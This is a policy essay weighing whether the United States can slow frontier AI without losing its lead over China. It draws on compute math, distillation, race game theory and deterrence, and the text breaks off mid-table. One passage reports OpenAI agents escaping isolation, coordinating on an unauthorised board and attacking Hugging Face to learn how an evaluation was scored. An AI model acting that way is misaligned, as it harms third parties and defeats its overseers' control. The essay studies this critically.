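A large advantage in computing power lets American companies slow down without losing much of their lead, because each step up in capability requires several times more computing power than the last. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. The companies could therefore stop using half their computing power for developing models, cutting their advantage to eightfold, and lose only about three months of lead. This assumes the past relationship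 between computing power and capability continues, which it may not if AI begins to do most of the research.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting" to "distillation", after cyclists who ride close behind another rider to escape the wind. A follower can draft by copying a model's outputs, by waiting until the specialised datasets and practice tasks used in training sell for a fraction of their original price, or by adopting a technique that American companies have already paid to test. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting gains China somewhat more than six and a half months. But the estimate rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments while developing R1, and other analysts' figures vary a good deal.

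Chinese companies may be close behind because they use their chips more cleverly. They have had to use chips sparingly, and Kumari mentions their more efficient versions of the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. ChinaTalk replies that American companies can run more experiments and so probably find more such improvements, and that efficiency gains spread between the two countries in both directions. This seems right, but it is based on expectation rather than measurement.

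### What Amodei's limit allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he warns, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. He expects those projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if they avoided disaster, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

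Amodei therefore wants to make the lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wants America and its allies to keep the chip restrictions, prevent distillation and theft, block smuggling, and close off China's remote access to foreign data centres. Kumari reports that he believes such measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

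The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that he is asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the restrictions slow China by more than pacing slows America. It is uncertain whether they would, and Washington had not adopted several of them by September 2026. NDTV reports that the Trump administration had avoided harsher action against chip smuggling in South-East Asia and had not put sanctions on companies that distilled American models.

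The bigger difficulty is the length of the lead. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says in the November sequel that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his own rule, that allows six to 12 months of slowing, so even a 12-month lead would give him only one extra year. Any more time would have to come from restrictions that lengthen the lead, from China slowing because America does, or from an agreement with Beijing. He expects that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet, and restrictions that take three to five years to work would come too late to prevent that.

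Anthropic has actually done much less. It postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But Anthropic's delay need not reduce America's lead, since American companies are usually only a few months apart and another of them can hold the lead. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. A law that delayed every American company, however, would reduce the national lead.

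### How long a lead lasts at half speed

Let *G* be the lead in months and *s* the leader's speed as a share of its normal speed. Let *c* be the share of the follower's progress that depends on copying the leader. Suppose that both normally advance by one month of progress per month. When the leader slows to *s*, the follower's own work continues at full speed but the copied part slows with the leader, so the follower's speed is (1 − *c*) + *c* × *s*. The gap then closes each month by

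(1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*),

and the two are level after

*T* = *G* / [(1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)] months.

If a leader with a seven-month lead slows to half speed and the follower copies nothing, the gap closes by half a month each month and the follower catches up after 14 months. If half of the follower's progress depends on copying the leader, that half slows too, so the gap closes by (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 months each month and the follower catches up after 28 months.

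The time gained for safety is shorter than the time to parity, because the leader is still advancing. Each month at half speed delays the leader's arrival at any given capability by half a month, so 14 months yield seven months of delay and 28 months yield 14. In general, the delay gained before parity is *G* / (1 − *c*), whether the leader slows slightly for a long time or sharply for a short time.

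| Lead | Share of the follower's progress that depends on copying | Months to parity with the leader at half speed | Months of delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 14 | 7 |
| 7 months | A quarter | 19 | 9 |
| 7 months | Half | 28 | 14 |
| 12 months | None | 24 | 12 |
| 12 months | Half | 48 | 24 |

Amodei's extra year is possible if the lead is 12 months, or if the lead is seven months and half of China's progress is copied. A two-year delay would require a 12-month lead and the same amount of copying. These figures assume that the leader is willing to use up its whole lead. If it wanted to keep a three-month lead, a seven-month lead with half of China's progress copied would allow eight months of delay instead of 14.

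### Whether slowing America slows China

The value of one half for *c* is an assumption that the Institute for Progress's estimate doesn't quite support. The think tank estimated that distillation erases half of the lead America should get from its chips, but this concerns how far behind China is, not how fast it advances. Without copying, Chinese companies might advance just as quickly from further behind.

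On that reading, China's unaided work is 13 months behind and would take 26 months to catch up if America moved at half speed. But China would keep what it had already copied, so it would catch up sooner, after 13 to 26 months. America would gain half that time as delay, between six and a half and 13 months. This is less than the 14 months in the table, but most of that range is still more than the simple view allows, which is a delay no longer than America's lead.

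A slowdown would take little from Chinese companies at first, because they could still copy American models that they had not yet matched. The effect would grow as they approached the frontier and had less left to copy. To pass it, they would need to do original research with a fraction of the chips American companies have. Nobody knows how much that would slow them, since no Chinese model has been at the frontier on Epoch's index since 2023.

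ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or on their use of AI for research would erase a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it. It expects less harm from a rule that made companies wait an extra six months before releasing finished models. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might even widen. But such a rule would not slow development.

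Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale by distilling them, which means training their own models on the American models' output. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had exchanged 16 million messages with its models for this purpose. About 13 million of those were part of a campaign by MiniMax that concentrated on agentic coding. ChinaTalk also describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, reported in September. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

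Those are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Hiding the model's reasoning is also less useful in coding, because Claude edits files and runs tests on the developer's machine, where anyone can record those actions. A Chinese company can train on the recorded actions and check the resulting code by running it.

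If the defences did work, an American slowdown would slow China less. Suppose half of China's progress depends on copying and America blocks all of it. China would drop to half speed whatever America did. America could then drop to half speed too and keep its seven-month lead indefinitely. Slowing further would no longer slow China, so each additional month of delay would shorten the lead by a month. Effective action against distillation is therefore better for America than relying on China's dependence on copying, but the two benefits don't add up, because blocking the copying removes the dependence.

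### Safety rules and chip policy

Scott Alexander thinks most people worry about the wrong policy. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. He considers the effect of safety rules "too small to matter" compared with that lead, and thinks they might even help.

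His conversion lets us compare safety rules with chip exports. If safety rules used up 1 per cent of American companies' computing power, the American advantage would fall from 10-fold to 9.9-fold, which would shorten a lead of one to two years by about two to three days. If looser export controls let China double its computing power, the advantage would fall to fivefold and the lead would shrink by about four to seven months. The 1 per cent and the doubling are hypothetical, but the rules would have to use up a very large share of computing power to shorten the lead by a similar amount.

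Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, also called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat its testimony with some caution. Alexander reaches a similar view from the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, a figure others can check.

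Alexander's argument is a good answer to anyone who opposes testing or reporting requirements because of China, but it doesn't show that slowing the frontier would use up little of the American lead. A rule that causes a few days' delay isn't meant to slow the frontier, whereas Amodei wants to gain a year or more, which would use up a large part of the lead. By Alexander's figures, though, preventing one doubling of China's computing power would preserve enough of the lead to allow several months of delay.

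### Theft, self-sufficiency and the limits of a lead

If China's government stole the weights of the best American model, it would have that model at once, and the formula for gradual catching up would no longer apply. China would still need chips to run many copies and to train a successor, so America's advantage in computing power could reopen the gap, as long as the next model stayed secret and the stolen one could not do most of the research on its replacement.

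Slowing development can raise or lower the risk that a model is stolen. A company that keeps a finished model in-house for longer gives thieves more time to reach it before it is out of date, but the company can also use the delay to improve its defences. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to strengthen security around the new model's weights.

Export controls may also weaken with time. NDTV reports that Xi is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in every part of the AI industry and that the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed despite the restrictions. Controls that drive Chinese buyers to Huawei give it the customers and revenue it needs to improve. Beijing can also retaliate by limiting exports of the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

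How much China's progress toward chip self-sufficiency matters depends on when the dangerous period for AI comes. Alexander says that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If he is right, China will become self-sufficient too late for it to matter much. If powerful AI takes 15 years, America could face a rival that its own policies had pushed to do without American chips. Slowing AI development makes this somewhat more likely, because Chinese chipmakers keep improving while American AI companies wait.

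Lifland (2026), who favors slowing, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing. He thinks a delay of seven or even 14 months is worth having but won't solve the problem.

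If America used most of a seven-month lead on a slowdown in 2027 and a more dangerous model appeared in 2028, it would have little room for a second delay. This is a reason to wait for the right moment, as Aschenbrenner advises. Amodei thinks that moment has come. America could rebuild part of its lead after a slowdown, since the lead comes largely from chips it would still own. But that would mean racing again, probably with more dangerous models than those of 2026.

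## When rivalry is a reason to slow down

Competition can make AI more dangerous, because a developer that is afraid of losing has a reason to skimp on safety. Comparing only who will have the technology first misses this effect, since it treats the danger as fixed. If the effect is large enough, the rivalry that Trump cites against slowing down is a reason to slow down.

### How competition erodes caution

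The standard model of this effect is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, however careful the losers were.

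A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

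*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that level no team gains by changing its own choice, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more hostility mean less safety. A higher *µ* means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Knowledge also matters. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of *Δ* in capability, its safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitterly hostile rival therefore runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The formulas give these risks when *µ* = 1:

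| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When hostility is moderate, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More competitors usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case weak teams take risks and strong ones don't, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

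The percentages depend on invented inputs, so only the direction in which they change is informative. The model supports the view of Anthropic and Aschenbrenner that a long lead allows more caution. It also supports reducing hostility, which Armstrong and colleagues propose doing by sharing discoveries, merging projects and building trust between countries. But the columns for *e* = 1 assume that a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A government that feared extinction more than defeat would have a lower *e* and take more care than those columns suggest.

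Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that competition already leads companies to cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to test one. Better testing methods could explain some of the change, but Brundage replies that they should also have led companies to fix more of the known faults before release. He notes that OpenAI still had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

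His examples mostly concern competition among American companies, so they are better evidence for a rule that binds all American developers than for the claim that the United States and China make each other careless.

### A game for two countries

A simple game shows when a country should slow down. Two countries each choose to race or to slow. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, a disaster is worth 0 to both, and if both slow, each gets 60. Let *q* be the chance of disaster when one country races alone and *p* the chance when both race. A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster. If both race and there is no disaster, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 60 on average. These numbers are illustrative.

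| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow | 60 | 20 × (1 − *q*) |
| We race | 100 × (1 − *q*) | 60 × (1 − *p*) |

The best choice depends on the two risks:

| Risks | Both slow | We race alone | We slow alone | Both race | Our best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.2, *p* = 0.3 | 60 | 80 | 16 | 42 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.6 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 24 | Do what the rival does |
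| *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.9 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 6 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

When the risks are lowest, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival slows (80 rather than 60) or races (42 rather than 16). Both therefore race and get 42, although each would get 60 if both slowed. A promise to slow is worth little because each country gains by breaking it.

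At *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6 the game is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to slow only if the other does. Racing alone now brings only 50, so neither country wants to race if its rival slows. But a country that slows while its rival races gets 10, instead of the 24 it would get by racing too. Two countries that both want to slow can still end up racing because each expects the other to race.

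At *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, a country is better off slowing even if it knows its rival will race, because a second racer makes disaster almost certain. This is the only one of the three cases where slowing makes sense without cooperation.

Under these payoffs, a country prefers to slow down alongside its rival when *q* is above 0.4. It prefers to slow down while its rival races when *p* is above (2 + *q*)/3, which is about 0.83 when *q* is 0.5. If only the second condition holds, as with *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, the result is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to race if the other will slow down.

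A country in a trust dilemma doesn't need to be certain that its rival will slow down, and it needs less confidence when a joint race would be more dangerous. At *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, slowing is better if the chance that the rival will slow is above 58 per cent. If *p* rises to 0.8, a 17 per cent chance is enough.

The results depend on how bad each outcome is assumed to be. If a disaster counts as −200 instead of 0, because it might mean extinction, a country prefers joint restraint once *q* is above about 13 per cent. If it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster and counts both as 0, slowing alone is worth 0, so racing is the best response if the rival races, unless disaster is certain.

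### Which game America and China are in

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence puts the two countries in a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as people who want to race do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race would then be self-defeating. The winner would first have to avoid a war with rivals that wanted to stop it, and then keep control of a system stronger than any army. Even if it did both, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

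In the worked game, all three dangers would count towards *q*, which could then exceed 40 per cent even if loss of control were fairly unlikely. But Katzke and Futerman don't estimate any of them. They claim that any non-negligible chance of such outcomes would make both countries prefer restraint. That is too strong, since at *q* = 0.2 racing alone is still better than joint slowing. In one of their own examples, America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad will still build it. They answer that China would hold back too if it trusted America to, but America can't assume that China would hold back.

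Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask how bad a disaster must be before a pause serves a country's own interests. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of disaster, while a country that pauses can still win later with no risk of disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Each country's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how uncertain the technology is.

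When two countries are equally capable and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale), the formulas give a trust dilemma if *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both countries race, and above it each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then a less reliable way to win.

A lead makes the two countries' interests diverge. Suppose the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. With little uncertainty, the leader would join its rival's pause once *C* reached about 0.4, but the rival would not join the leader's pause until *C* reached 2.8. With a much longer lead, the leader may pause on its own while its rival races to catch up. America's lead may therefore make a pause easier for Washington to accept than for Beijing.

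The model favours a moratorium because it assumes a pause is perfectly safe and ignores the benefits a pause would delay. It also assumes a single round of play and a race that ends when one country succeeds. On the other hand, it leaves out the pressure to cut corners that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because a winner that raced faces the same 15 per cent risk whether or not its rival also raced. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

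In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude, without using a formal model, that a race with China would expose America to three risks: losing, starting a war and losing control of AI. They assume that general AI may arrive within a few decades or sooner and that superintelligence could follow quickly. They doubt that the two countries are racing yet, because they see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and because Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. They worry that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one.

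Rendall and colleagues advise avoiding a race and doing more safety research, both alone and with China. No country wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They are less sure about restricting capabilities, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Their paper therefore supports avoiding a race more strongly than it supports slowing down.

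Sharing safety research would make racing less dangerous for both countries, but it would also give them less reason to slow. If it cut *q* from 0.5 to 0.2 and *p* from 0.6 to 0.3, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would race and get 42 each, which is better than the 24 they would get from racing at the higher risks but worse than the 60 they would get if they trusted each other to slow.

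### When the country behind attacks

A country that expects to lose the race might attack the leader's project. Katzke and Futerman think that if Chinese spies can steal America's research, racing won't get America far ahead, and if they can't, China has a reason to strike before America finishes. America could avoid that threat only if China didn't understand the stakes, if America could keep an enormous project secret, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning. In the last case, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

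Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. Rivals would have a reason to attack whether or not the country could control its AI, because either outcome would endanger them. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they propose that countries build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

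Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China will be willing to attack, and will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. The third is that America will back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the probabilities at 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier claims hold, so the whole prediction is about 25 per cent likely. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not.

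Critics doubt several steps in the argument for MAIM. Unlike a nuclear launch, an AI project has no clear moment at which it becomes intolerable, so America could expand its training runs gradually without ever giving China a clear reason to strike. China might fear retaliation too much to attack, or count on stealing the model instead. America might also move its training underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney collects these objections along with replies to them. A threat can deter without a precise red line, and China could begin with cyberattacks to show that it was serious. Today's computing power is also concentrated in a few places, and moving it would take time.

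Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that China would attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack, because America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the balance of power shift. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

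The worked game shows another problem with MAIM. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 80. If sabotage always succeeded but only put both countries back where they would have been had they slowed, the racer would get 60, the same as if it had never raced. The only deterrent would be the money it had wasted. If instead there were a 30 per cent chance that the attack led to a war as bad as a disaster, and the project otherwise went ahead, racing alone would be worth 56, and the country would prefer to slow. Sabotage must be dangerous to deter much, so putting data centres in remote places, which makes sabotage less dangerous, also weakens the deterrent.

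The fear of attack also complicates the case for a long lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race. But a rival that is far behind has more reason to think sabotage is its last chance. James Fearon, in the same collection as Brundage, thinks the rival would usually be wrong, because AI is unlikely to let anyone destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

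Brundage adds that war could begin without anyone deciding to attack. Automated weapons and AI advisers on both sides might respond to each other faster than leaders could step in, which he compares to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Slowing frontier development might allow time to agree on precautions, but it would not by itself stop armies from automating with the models they already had.

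### The case that delay is more dangerous

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race might make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is before general AI arrives, when countries know it is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She draws on the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself look like preparations for attack and lead others to arm. AI makes this worse because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see progress hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. A country that can't tell how far behind it is may decide to strike early, and the longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

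Kreps also expects general AI, once it exists, to make crises easier to manage. It could simulate how a blockade or a set of sanctions would play out, warn leaders how a rival might interpret a military move, and give both sides similar forecasts of the consequences. Governments and companies could run separate systems with common rules for testing them and reporting the results.

On this view, slowing prolongs the dangerous period, which a comparison of leads does not take into account. How much this matters depends on how near general AI is. A year's delay lengthens the period by about 7 per cent if general AI is 15 years away, the low end of the range Kreps assumed in 2025, but by half if it is two years away. Her argument is therefore strongest under the short timelines that lead other people to favour slowing down.

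She wants speed with safeguards. Her proposal depends on countries being able to follow one another's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and energy use. She admits that this openness creates another prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She also accepts that models will sometimes make things up, and wants armed forces to test them early and agree on how to respond to errors.

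A hostile race makes this openness less likely, since each side has more to hide. Openness might not make the race safer either. In the results table of *Racing to the Precipice*, two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities run a higher risk than two that know nothing about capabilities. When hostility is moderate, though, teams that know everyone's capability run a lower risk than teams that know only their own, which gives her some support.

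Her historical example does not support her conclusion well. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty in the early nuclear age. But the atomic bomb existed throughout those years, so its arrival had not ended the uncertainty. Brundage notes that the Cold War became more stable only after the two sides had spent a long time developing ideas about deterrence, investing in diplomacy and setting up contacts between their armed forces. That history is a reason to want more time, provided governments use it to talk.

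Kreps also focuses mainly on war between countries that control their AI. Even if she is right that delay makes such a war more likely, losing control of AI could be the greater danger.

### Whether governments will believe the danger

The case for restraint also depends on what both governments believe about the risks, because one sceptical government is enough to cause a race that the other believes will probably end in disaster. Suppose Washington thinks *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, while Beijing thinks they are 0.2 and 0.3. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Knowing this, Washington will race too, and by its own estimate will get 24 instead of 60.

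The available estimates won't convince a sceptic. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. That shows many experts are worried, but there is no track record from which to measure how often building superintelligence goes wrong. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, citing the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, and he has since called the danger a hoax.

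The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is more concrete evidence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

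Rendall and colleagues cite the incident, along with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident also supports the worked game's assumption that a disaster harms both countries, since the agents targeted another organisation's computers. It weakens the argument that developers would notice a problem in time, because OpenAI took a week to trace the incident to its own agents.

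But the incident was not a full loss of control. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it identified them, and the damage was small. Agents that attack computers to learn how a test is scored are not necessarily seeking power or trying to avoid shutdown. A government also can't determine from a single incident whether *q* is 5 per cent or 50, especially for systems much more capable than these.

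The incident also doesn't show that rivalry was to blame, since a company with no competitors could have failed to isolate its agents too. To blame the race, investigators would need evidence that OpenAI had skipped precautions to save time. Better isolation might have prevented the attack without slowing development. The case for slowing is stronger if developers can't make such safeguards reliable as quickly as their models improve, but one failure isn't enough to show that.

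## Whether rival states want to sell or to destroy

The case for racing assumes that a rival that took the lead in AI would turn its advantage against everyone else. The commercial-motive argument denies this. It claims that a rival state gains more by selling to other countries than by destroying them, so its progress in AI is less dangerous than people fear. In steps:

1. A state gets part of its wealth and power from trade.
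2. A destroyed country buys nothing and supplies nothing.
3. Governments know this and want to stay rich.
4. A rival with better AI will therefore use it mainly to win customers.

Few writers on AI, if any, have published the argument in this form. Graylin comes closest in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He thinks the competition looks less like an arms race than a platform race, in which companies compete for users and developers and several can prosper at once. He also says that governments "still fear reprisals and the risk of escalation", while hackers and terrorists would not hesitate. But fear of reprisals is a different motive from wanting customers. If AI let a country block retaliation, that fear would disappear, but the country would still have reason to want customers.

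The argument weakens the case for racing because it lowers the expected harm from a rival's victory. In the earlier example, where domination by a rival counted as 100 units of harm, slowing was better once the probability of losing control of AI passed 20 per cent. If a rival that won would mostly sell things, and the harm was only 25 units, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent.

Some arguments for restraint are also weaker if China mainly wants markets. America then has less reason to withhold its best models or chips for fear that China will turn them into weapons, and both countries have less reason to slow down so that neither can use AI to attack the other. Arguments based on loss of control are unaffected, because a system that escapes its developers does damage even if they only meant to sell it.

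The second premise is almost obviously true, but Aschenbrenner, Vance and Amodei fear that China will dominate, and few people in this debate fear that it will destroy America. A conqueror can leave the factories standing and dictate the terms of trade, so the argument works only if a state gains more by selling to its rival than by either ruling or destroying it.

### Chinese companies' customers abroad

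Chinese AI companies want foreign users and are getting them. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American ones. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

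OpenRouter's figures overstate the Chinese share of the world market because they leave out requests that customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through the big cloud companies, which is how many businesses buy American models. The remaining 80 trillion tokens went to models outside the top nine, some of them presumably American.

Chinese open models also lead in downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. The Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold in a year. By February, 70 per cent of new derivatives (models made by adapting a published one) were based on Chinese models. Hugging Face (2026) puts China's share of the past year's downloads lower, at 41 per cent.

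Downloads are a weak sign of use. Lambert and Brand's count includes requests from bots and automated software tests, and about three-quarters of the downloads are of small models. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees adds only one download to the count. The direction of the shift is clearer than the size of the gap, because the same shift appears in OpenRouter's data.

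Low prices explain much of the demand for Chinese models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports an OpenRouter employee's estimate that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less to run. Lindy, a startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions. Users are also paying for Chinese models, since JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* calculates that free ones account for only about 10 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. DeepSeek has stayed at the top since raising prices for its flagship models in August, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. However, Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and DeepSeek's most-used model is a "Flash" version, usually the cheaper kind.

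Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without paying the developer. Graylin explains that the companies that do this make their money elsewhere or want something other than money. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud services. DeepSeek wanted to recruit researchers. MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models, and it earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access to them abroad. But Yicai Global notes that foreign competitors do better when customers pay for high-value work, and that Chinese companies struggle to turn their traffic into income.

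This is good evidence about how companies behave, but the argument concerns states. Graylin himself thinks the open-weight strategy grew out of competition between Chinese companies rather than from a government plan, although he adds that Beijing can direct the companies when it sees a vital interest at stake. Beijing may soon do so. Graylin says in *Virtual Fireside* (Grace and Graylin) that China's commerce ministry has asked companies about tighter export controls on the country's own advanced models, including limits on foreigners downloading the weights. He describes an unresolved fight between officials who see openness as the fastest way to spread Chinese AI and officials who have begun to treat the best models as strategic assets.

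A state can also sell products abroad while building up its military. The United States sells software to most of the world and has the world's most expensive military. A Chinese company can sell a coding model to a startup in California while China's army uses a similar one to plan cyberattacks, so sales figures are weak evidence of what the army intends.

### What "losing" to China could mean

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery complains that people who say America must win the AI race rarely explain what losing would involve. He identifies three outcomes they might have in mind. China might overthrow the American government, perhaps while taking over the world. China might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its way of governing, as many now copy America's. Or China's government might become so secure that nobody could overthrow it.

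Panickssery doesn't make the commercial-motive argument, but his distinctions show where it applies.

| What losing means | What a rival's wish to sell does to the danger |
|---|---|
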